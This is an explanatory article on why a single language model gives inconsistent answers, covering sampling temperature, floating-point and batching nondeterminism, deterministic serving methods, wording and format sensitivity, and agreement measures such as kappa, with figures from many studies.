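# Inconsistent answers from a single language model, and how far they can be trusted in research and decisions

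## What does it mean for a language model to be inconsistent?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A user types a question or an instruction, called the prompt, and the model's continuation serves as the answer. That answer can change when the user asks the same question again or words it differently. The model may also answer a related question in a way that conflicts with its first answer. People now use these models to label research data, to stand in for survey respondents and to get medical, legal and financial advice. For all of these uses, it matters how large the inconsistencies are and whether asking more times removes them.

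### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. In the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It adds that token to the text and then computes new scores for the next one.

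A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, write out the standard formula. A token v with score z(v) gets the probability

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens u. A low temperature stretches the differences between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. A high one flattens them.

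Take the question "Did the Eiffel Tower open before the Brooklyn Bridge?" The correct answer is no, since the bridge opened in 1883 and the tower in 1889. Suppose that a model scores "No" one point above "Yes" and that no other token has a real chance. At temperature 1 the formula gives "No" 73% and "Yes" 27%. At 0.5 "No" rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score, which is "No" every time. At temperature 1, then, this model gives the wrong answer in about 27 of every 100 runs, although its scores never change. (A run is one response to one prompt in a fresh session.)

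Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they compute the scores for each new token partly from the tokens they have already picked. One chance difference early on can therefore change the rest of the response. Anthropic warns that even at a temperature of zero, the same input may produce different responses because of how the servers do arithmetic. Users of some recent models cannot lower the temperature at all. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud service, gives 1.0 as the only value that the June 2026 model accepts, and the programming site Real Python reports the same restriction for every Claude model since Opus 4.6. To get a steadier answer from these models, users have to run them several times and combine the results.

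### One question, three kinds of inconsistency

The simplest case is a model that answers "No" to the Eiffel Tower question on one run and "Yes" on the next under the same configuration, meaning the same model version, prompt, answer format and settings. A model's repeatability is how far its runs agree under one configuration. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open-source models each multiple-choice question ten times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperature. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters seemed to do much better.

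Now suppose the user types "Is it true that the Eiffel Tower opened earlier than the Brooklyn Bridge?" The meaning is the same, but the tokens differ, so the model computes different scores, and this time "Yes" may score higher than "No". At temperature zero, the model would then always answer "No" to one wording and "Yes" to the other. This is called design sensitivity, which means that answers change with the wording, order, format or grouping of questions even though the questions themselves stay the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) isolates the effect by turning off random sampling and accepting only rewordings with strictly the same meaning. Across 13 models and four datasets of factual and mathematical questions, the answers still changed substantially with the wording.

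A third user asks the model both "Did the Eiffel Tower open before the Brooklyn Bridge?" and "Did the Brooklyn Bridge open before the Eiffel Tower?" and gets "Yes" twice. The model could give the same answer every time each question is asked, but the two answers are incoherent because they cannot both be right. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) traces such contradictions to several sources. Some models favour one relation, such as answering "before" more often than "after". Others date the same event differently from one question to the next, or work out the relation correctly with the events in reverse order and then fail to flip it.

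Incoherence can also appear between a model's work and its own check of that work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct option, and then to solve the rewritten question. A model could answer the original correctly, rewrite it correctly, and then fail to choose "none of the above".

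### What more runs can remove

A lender might use two prompts that ask a model the same thing: how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the answers average 60 under prompt A and 70 under prompt B, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The lender learns little from running each prompt once, because prompt A will produce the higher number about a third of the time if the answers follow a bell curve.

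Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of scatter, which is run-to-run noise. The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the value it would settle on, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It falls from 15 points with one run to 3 points with 25 runs and half a point with 900. By then the lender knows the two averages almost exactly, and they are still 60 and 70. More runs will not close this ten-point gap, which is a persistent discrepancy.

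The lender could average the two prompts' answers and report 65. This gives both wordings equal weight, which may be sensible, but the runs don't show that 65 is right. If applicants like this one repay half the time, both answers are too high, and so is their average.

Looking only at a model's modal answer, the one it gives most often over a set of runs, can completely hide its inconsistency. If a model answers "Yes" in 60% of runs under one wording and 70% under another, the modal answer is "Yes" both times. If the rates were 45% and 55%, the same ten-point gap would change the modal answer from "No" to "Yes".

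*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured variation both between repeated runs of the same task design and between different designs. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers varied whether a model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times. The estimated share of offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points between runs of the same design and 5.6 points between designs, more than 15 times as much. Averaging a thousand runs of one design would nearly eliminate the variation between runs but would not reduce the variation between designs. The ratio depends on the task, and may well be smaller for questions with a definite answer,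 because offensiveness is a matter of judgement.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

When two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so disagreement limits how high their average accuracy can be. If two runs over 100 such questions disagree on 10, at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the average accuracy of the two runs is at most 95%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two runs that agree on all 100 questions could be wrong on all 100.

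In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature zero and then repeats, with the same meaning but not necessarily the same words, in all 15 further runs at temperature 0.5. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or even rose slightly. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, which Tan and colleagues did not test, repeating a question will be unable to expose a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

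Repeating a task still gives some information about whether a model is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models on multi-step tasks. The models generally did better on tasks they handled the same way each time, but this pattern reversed on hard tasks. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, the automatic scoring marked 52 as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a form the scoring failed to recognise, which leaves roughly 36 real errors, more than half of the 61 cases.

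Other comparisons find no link, or the opposite one. Shyr and colleagues ran medical cases 100 times per prompt on three older models and found that stability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models and found that those that agreed more with their own earlier output also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a given model may be right more often on the questions where its runs agree even if the steadier of two models is not the more accurate one.

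Some variation is not a fault. If you ask a model ten times for the opening line of a short story, you probably want ten different lines. A workable test is whether the answers could all be acceptable together, which a "Yes" and a "No" to the same question about the Brooklyn Bridge could not be. In *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the research, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) list originality and brainstorming among the uses that benefit from lower consistency. They add that inconsistent output can prompt users to read more critically and check other sources. That seems doubtful for the many users who ask only once and never see the other answer.

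### Competing vocabularies

Novikova and colleagues also found that researchers have no agreed definition of consistency, and that the definitions in use sometimes contradict each other. For example, Tan and colleagues call a model "self-consistent" when it gives the same answer over repeated runs, while Mancoridis and Hitzig use the term for agreement between what a model generates and how it later judges the result. "Reproducibility" can also be misread. Shyr and colleagues take the term from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, where it means agreement under different, pre-specified conditions. In their study, the conditions that differ are the prompts. Readers therefore need to know which quantity the researchers measured to interpret a claim such as "consistent models make more mistakes".

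A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for survey research in the United States, set out four criteria for judging the use of AI in a report that AAPOR (2026) released on 8 May. The report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), treats validity as a precondition for everything else, because a model that consistently codes sarcasm when the researcher wants hostility is no use.

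| AAPOR criterion | What the researcher compares | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Outputs with the concept that the task should capture | None |
| Performance | Outputs with a benchmark, such as human labels | Accuracy |
| Reliability | Repeated runs of the same process | Repeatability |
| Sensitivity | Outputs under reasonable changes of prompt, input or model | Design sensitivity |

The last two matches are loose. Reliability in the AAPOR sense includes stability over time. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts survey responses into topics every week and slowly drifts, so that analysts mistake the drift for a change in public opinion. Repeatability is narrower because it holds the model version fixed. Sensitivity in the AAPOR sense covers swapping one model for another, whereas design sensitivity concerns a single model. Incoherence has no criterion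 of its own. The closest is a check, listed under validity, for implausible combinations of answers from a simulated respondent. The task force also makes an exception for models that help draft survey questions, where variation across prompts can be an asset because it gives a person alternatives to choose between.

### Agreement beyond chance

Most studies of repeatability need a number for how far two sets of labels agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one label is common. Two runs that both say "not offensive" nearly all the time will agree on most items even if neither has any grip on which tweets are offensive. Kappa corrects for this:

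κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and negative values mean less.

Suppose two runs label the same 100 items and agree on 90, and each run labels 20 items positive. If the runs were unrelated, both would label 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the items positive and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 negative, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

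The same 90% agreement can give very different values of kappa. If each run had labelled 50 of the 100 items positive, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. If each had labelled only 5 positive, 90% agreement would mean that the runs had no positive items in common, and kappa would be about −0.05.

This two-way version is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more runs by averaging agreement over all pairs of runs on each item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of runs, handles missing labels, and can count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one.

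In the tweet experiment, Reiter and colleagues report a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 across the three runs of a single design. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the exception, with values from 0.19 to 0.80. When the researchers compared different designs for the same model, median Cohen's kappa fell to 0.76. They used the most common label from each design's three runs, which removes some of the noise, so comparing single runs would probably have shown a larger drop. The median kappa for agreement with the human annotators' majority label was 0.54.

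## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random draw of each token. The draw is deliberate, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to limit it. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Both exclude improbable tokens that could derail a text, but still choose at random among the rest.

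The chance that two responses will differ grows with their length. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, the model will pick it throughout a 10-token answer in about 90% of runs, but throughout a 500-token answer in fewer than 1%. Two long responses from the same configuration will almost never match word for word, although they may well reach the same conclusion.

The random draws come from a program that calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. A user who fixes the seed should therefore get the same draws each time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lets programmers set the seed, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, it promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. Even if the draws are the same, the probabilities used to choose each word can shift slightly from run to run. Those shifts also explain why answers can differ at a temperature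 of zero.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which means a limited number of significant digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, illustrates the problem with a format that has room for three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can keep only 1250. How much it loses can depend on the order of the additions. In the following lines, 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

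(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the top line, 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so it disappears. In the bottom line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The engineers also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

A language model computes many long sums to score a single token, usually in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory but holds only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bfloat16 stores as exactly 1, while a 32-bit format keeps the difference.

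The order of additions changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. When a batch is large, each core can compute one request's whole sum. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum across several cores and combine the partial results. It might compute ((a + b) + c) + d for a prompt in a large batch and (a + b) + (c + d) for the same prompt in a small one. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user cannot see or control.

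A server that receives exactly the same batch twice will produce the same output twice, because the operations a model needs for generating text do not normally add numbers in order of arrival. Many engineers had blamed concurrency, believing that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. This makes the inconsistency easier to fix, because engineers can't easily control which core finishes first, but they can write software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

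Most of these rounding differences have no effect at temperature zero, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with probabilities of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter", where a shift of one thousandth is enough to swap them. Yuan and colleagues recorded a much larger shift in a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, after identical text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model picked "have" instead.

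After the flip, the two responses diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model one at a time, then again in batches that varied with traffic. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the next mismatch usually followed almost immediately. Part of that may come from comparing the responses position by position, since one extra word shifts every later word.

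Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

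That is strong evidence for the cause, but it doesn't show much about how often a user would get a different fact. Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are correct.

### What rounding does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these flips change the number of correct answers. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming tests at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, where the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic the standard deviation was zero.

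The standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, since gains on some problems largely cancel losses on others. If a researcher runs two models once each on a 30-problem test, a 5-point lead is very little evidence of which is better, even at temperature zero.

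Reasoning models were affected more than the others. They write much longer responses, which gives near-ties more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that their top two tokens were often very close in probability. Response length for a given AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models and at most about 200 for the other two. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers either average several runs at a temperature above zero and report error bars, or use 32-bit arithmetic to rely on a single run.

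### The price of identical answers

Deterministic serving means running a model so that identical requests always get identical responses. It is slower because the software can't use some of the shortcuts that make large batches efficient. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 requests to a small Qwen model took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving one component reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

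Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, and Gond and colleagues measured how much it slows a server when only some users need deterministic answers. With 10 ordinary requests running together, their server produced 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request required a deterministic answer instead, output fell to 415, because the server had to use the slower arithmetic for all 11 requests.

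An alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate text in the usual fast way and then checks it. At regular intervals, the server recomputes a block of recent tokens in a fixed arrangement that doesn't depend on traffic. If a token differs, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the last token that matched. Checking existing tokens is far more efficient than generating new ones, and more than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need deterministic answers skip the check.

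Neither method guarantees the same text on a different type of GPU, which may add numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, making rounding errors so small that flips are rare, though still possible. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also fix the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Those layers produced identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and the complete system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The rest of the model could in principle still give different results on different chips.

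These methods are for people who run the servers, so someone who uses a commercial chatbot benefits only if the provider adopts one. Gond and colleagues observe that deterministic serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of reproducing every response exactly. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a fixed output reveals only one of them. A user who always sees "eggs" can't know that "butter" was almost as likely. Similarly, if a model gives a dangerous response in 1% of runs, a safety tester who looks at one temperature-zero response per prompt will probably never see it, whereas a tester who samples 300 responses has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Joshi and colleagues would rather have providers keep the meaning of answers and the probabilities of different answers stable.

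This is a good argument against judging a model by a single temperature-zero response, but a much weaker one against deterministic arithmetic, which researchers can combine with random sampling. They can fix the order of additions and then draw 100 random answers using 100 recorded seeds. The sample will show how much the answers vary, and anyone with the same model, software and type of chip can reproduce all 100 exactly.

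### When the model or the prompt changes

Comparing runs measures repeatability only if the configuration stays the same. Users of hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, often can't verify that. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may replace a model with a newer version under the same name. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to responses to help programmers notice changes in its systems. It also offers dated snapshots, which are model versions that should stay fixed.

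Sometimes the prompt changes even though the user types the same thing. Cooper and colleagues discovered that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text on the two days. In the worst case, the date change added almost 38 percentage points to the share of prompts whose outputs differed between types of GPU, which looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

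Even a dated snapshot might perform better at some times than at others. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score across 6,930 responses was 0.63 out of 1. They found no long-term trend, but reported daily and weekly cycles that accounted for 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages. The highest and lowest points of the combined cycles were 14 percentage points apart. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to a compressed version of the model, but they did not test this.

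The evidence for the cycles is weaker than it appears from those figures. Tschisgale and Wulff checked almost 90 possible frequencies, each at the 5% significance level. Noise alone would make about four of them significant, and they found six. The averages also varied little more than they would have if the model performed equally well at all hours. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten a standard deviation of 0.26/√10, or 0.082. The actual figure, inferred from the published cycle strengths, was about 0.083. It would be more informative to run the same test on many questions, with a copy of an open model on the researchers' own hardware for comparison. Until then, their advice to spread data collection evenly over a full week is an easy precaution.

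*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers a wider range of questions. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. They also found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current.

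Asking a model the same question every day can't show why its answer changed. A different answer on Monday could come from random sampling, a model update or a web search that found a new page. It could also be correct, if the policy it describes changed over the weekend. For this reason, Full Fact scores timeliness separately from consistency.

It is also hard to know which model the public is using. In a separate analysis of misinformation in August 2026, Full Fact could not tell which versions people get in apps, so it tested three Gemini models through Google's service for developers. Google replied that these models were out of date and unrepresentative, and that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site consistently debunked them. Results from a developer service may not carry over to the app of the same name.

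### How often answers change in practice

The repeated multiple-choice tests by Pinhanez and colleagues also show that temperature matters far more for small models than for large ones. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their work, reports that small models typically answer 50% to 85% of questions consistently, a slightly wider range than their earlier figure. A question counts as answered consistently if the model picks the same option in at least 9 of 10 runs. The table gives the share of general-knowledge questions that met this standard in the preprint.

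| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

A model's overall score can hide nearly all of this inconsistency. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions that the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%, but its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Accuracy also varied little between repeats of the whole test, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points or less at the lowest and highest temperatures. It stayed stable because the model got almost the same number of questions right each time, even though which ones it got right changed.

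Larger and newer models are more consistent, even on open-ended questions. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from real chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times, at the default settings. By their measure, Llama 4 answered 97.4% of the prompts consistently, GPT-5.5 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. Although Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five, it gave the lowest-quality advice.

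Those percentages use a lenient definition of consistency. For every pair of responses, software estimated, from 0 to 1, whether the key sentences in one followed from those in the other. Kim and colleagues counted a prompt as consistently answered if the average over all 45 pairs was above 0.5. Suppose seven runs said a website was safe and three said it was not, and the software scored matching pairs 1 and conflicting pairs 0. With 24 matching pairs out of 45, the average would be 0.53, and the prompt would count as consistently answered. Yet a user who asked twice would have a 47% chance of getting conflicting advice.

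The strongest current models still get some easy questions wrong on some attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of individual attempts. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently, both on repeated attempts and across variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

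Independent errors could explain a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also don't measure repeatability, because a model can fail a family by getting a variant wrong even if it gives the same answer every time to the same prompt. They probably also overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the remaining errors.

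### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread in measured agreement comes from the number of runs and the rule for counting them. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question in 95% of runs. Two runs will agree about 90% of the time. Ten runs will all agree only 60% of the time, but at least nine of the ten will give the usual answer 91% of the time.

How often the answer changes depends partly on the task, because the task determines how evenly the model's probability is split between answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9%, sampling will almost never produce a different answer, and rounding errors won't change the result at temperature zero. If the probability is 55%, sampling will often change the answer. The same model will therefore change its answers far less, and can look much more dependable, on a test made up mostly of easy factual questions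 than on one full of borderline cases.

The rate also depends on whether the researcher compares whole texts or only the answers in them. Texts differ far more often. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the final choice or number was much more stable than the wording around it. The Feynman experiment is an extreme case, in which the model produced 80 different texts that did not disagree about where he was born at the point where they split. Most such variation is harmless for a researcher who extracts one label from each response.

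Comparing only final answers would miss differences that may matter to someone who reads the whole response. Kim and colleagues describe two highly rated responses from Claude Opus 4.7 to a user who asked whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's standard protocol, makes a site safe. One explained that HTTPS guarantees both that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls its domain name, while the other claimed that it guarantees only encryption.

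## How much do wording and presentation change the answer?

Rewording the questions in a test usually moves a model's average score by only a few points, but it can change the result on many individual questions. Kazem Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured both effects in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They ran 13 models at temperature zero on two tests of factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of maths (GSM8K and MATH-500).

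### Rewording the question

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote each new version from a hint, such as to reorder the clauses, use synonyms or adopt a casual tone. Faghih and colleagues discarded versions that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, and any that GPT-4.1 mini did not rate as interchangeable with it. A second model then had to confirm that the original and the new version each followed logically from the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test.

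Accuracy averaged over all wordings was typically within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings on up to 23% of questions, and at least two wordings led to different results on up to 48%. The 23% and 48% figures both come from the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. For GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result on 3% of GSM8K questions, 5% of MATH-500, 9% of TruthfulQA and 14% of SimpleQA.

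As with repeated runs, average accuracy can stay the same when wording or presentation changes, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The table shows this for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, with question counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Majority of wordings correct | Majority not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording correct | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Original wording not correct | 22 | 298 | 320 |
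| Total | 65 | 320 | 385 |

The model scores 65 out of 385, or 16.9%, either way, but 22 answers stopped being correct and 22 others became correct, so correctness changed on 11% of the questions. The published rate of change for this model is 23% because the factual tests grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the rate also counts changes between incorrect and not attempted. Those changes don't affect accuracy, but they matter to users, who are much better off with "I don't know" than with a confident mistake.

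### Right once or right every time

Faghih and colleagues also report how many questions a model gets right on at least one wording, and how many it gets right on all of them. They call the difference the reliability gap. These are some of the results for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Original wording | At least one wording | All wordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 32.0 points |
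| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 27.2 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 17.8 points |

They interpret the "at least one" figure as a measure of knowledge that the model has but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write its own answer, since it could name thousands of cities as the capital of France. This interpretation seems too generous, because a model that gives similar probabilities to two plausible answers will produce the right one on some wordings by chance.

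The gap also grows with the number of wordings tested, just as ten runs are less likely than two to all agree. Gaps are therefore comparable only between tests that use similar numbers of wordings.

To recover some of the missing answers, the researchers asked seven models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions themselves before answering. Six gave more correct answers, but several of these mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 did better, rising from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no change in wrong answers.

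All 13 models are older than the current leading ones, which are probably steadier. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models changed their answers less, and models that reasoned first also changed them less on average. But while reasoning reduced Qwen 3 32B's rate of change from 14% to 10% on TruthfulQA, it raised the rate from 15% to 21% on SimpleQA, where the model rarely answered correctly. The problem probably remains, since even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test failed some families of close variants. Some of those failures, however, may have come from repeated attempts.

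Changing the language can also affect accuracy. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, covers up to 33 leading models and 13 languages, according to allAfrica (2026). According to a Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), five models answered in all 13 languages, and accuracy was above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Unlike the effect of a paraphrase, the effect of language goes in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it out.

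### Option order and formatting

A multiple-choice question can be presented in different ways without changing its wording. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial formatting changes could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (cited in Faghih et al.).

Later experiments found smaller but still considerable differences. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested open models from 2024 on the same questions under ten different instructions. When asked who was on the $500 bill, Llama 3.1 70B correctly chose William McKinley under one instruction but chose Benjamin Franklin under another. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. That range excludes one instruction, which required a single-letter reply and lowered every model's score.

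Only some of the ten instructions told the model to reason step by step. That instruction changes how the model works as well as how the question is presented, so not all of this variation is design sensitivity in the strict sense.

Nalbandyan and colleagues also reordered the options in MMLU-Pro, placing every correct answer at A, then every one at B, and so on. Accuracy moved by 4 to 13.5 points, and Llama 3.1 405B could appear to lead the 70B version by 1 point or by 12, depending on the order. This method is good at exposing a preference for a letter, because a model that favours A does well when A is always right. In an ordinary test, the correct answers are spread over the letters, so much of the preference's effect on the total score would cancel out, but it would still make the model get some individual questions wrong.

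### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the question itself. For the multiple-choice tests, they first used a common shortcut in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. This can misjudge the answer when the model would have written it in another form.

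With the shortcut, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became far more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

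This convincingly explains very large swings in average accuracy, but it explains much less about changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test, and on 73% of the questions all 12 templates led to the same verdict. They present this as evidence of robustness, but correctness changed on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it changed on 48%. A question counts as changed if even one of the 12 results differs, so the typical template changes far fewer answers. Still, the standard deviation of average accuracy could not have revealed these changes, because gains and losses can cancel out, as they do in the TruthfulQA table above, where both totals are 65.

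Rigid scoring can't explain most of the changes in the Maryland experiment either. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. On the factual tests, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. But people did not check those grades, so some apparent changes may be grading errors, especially those between "incorrect" and "not attempted", because a vague answer could be graded either way.

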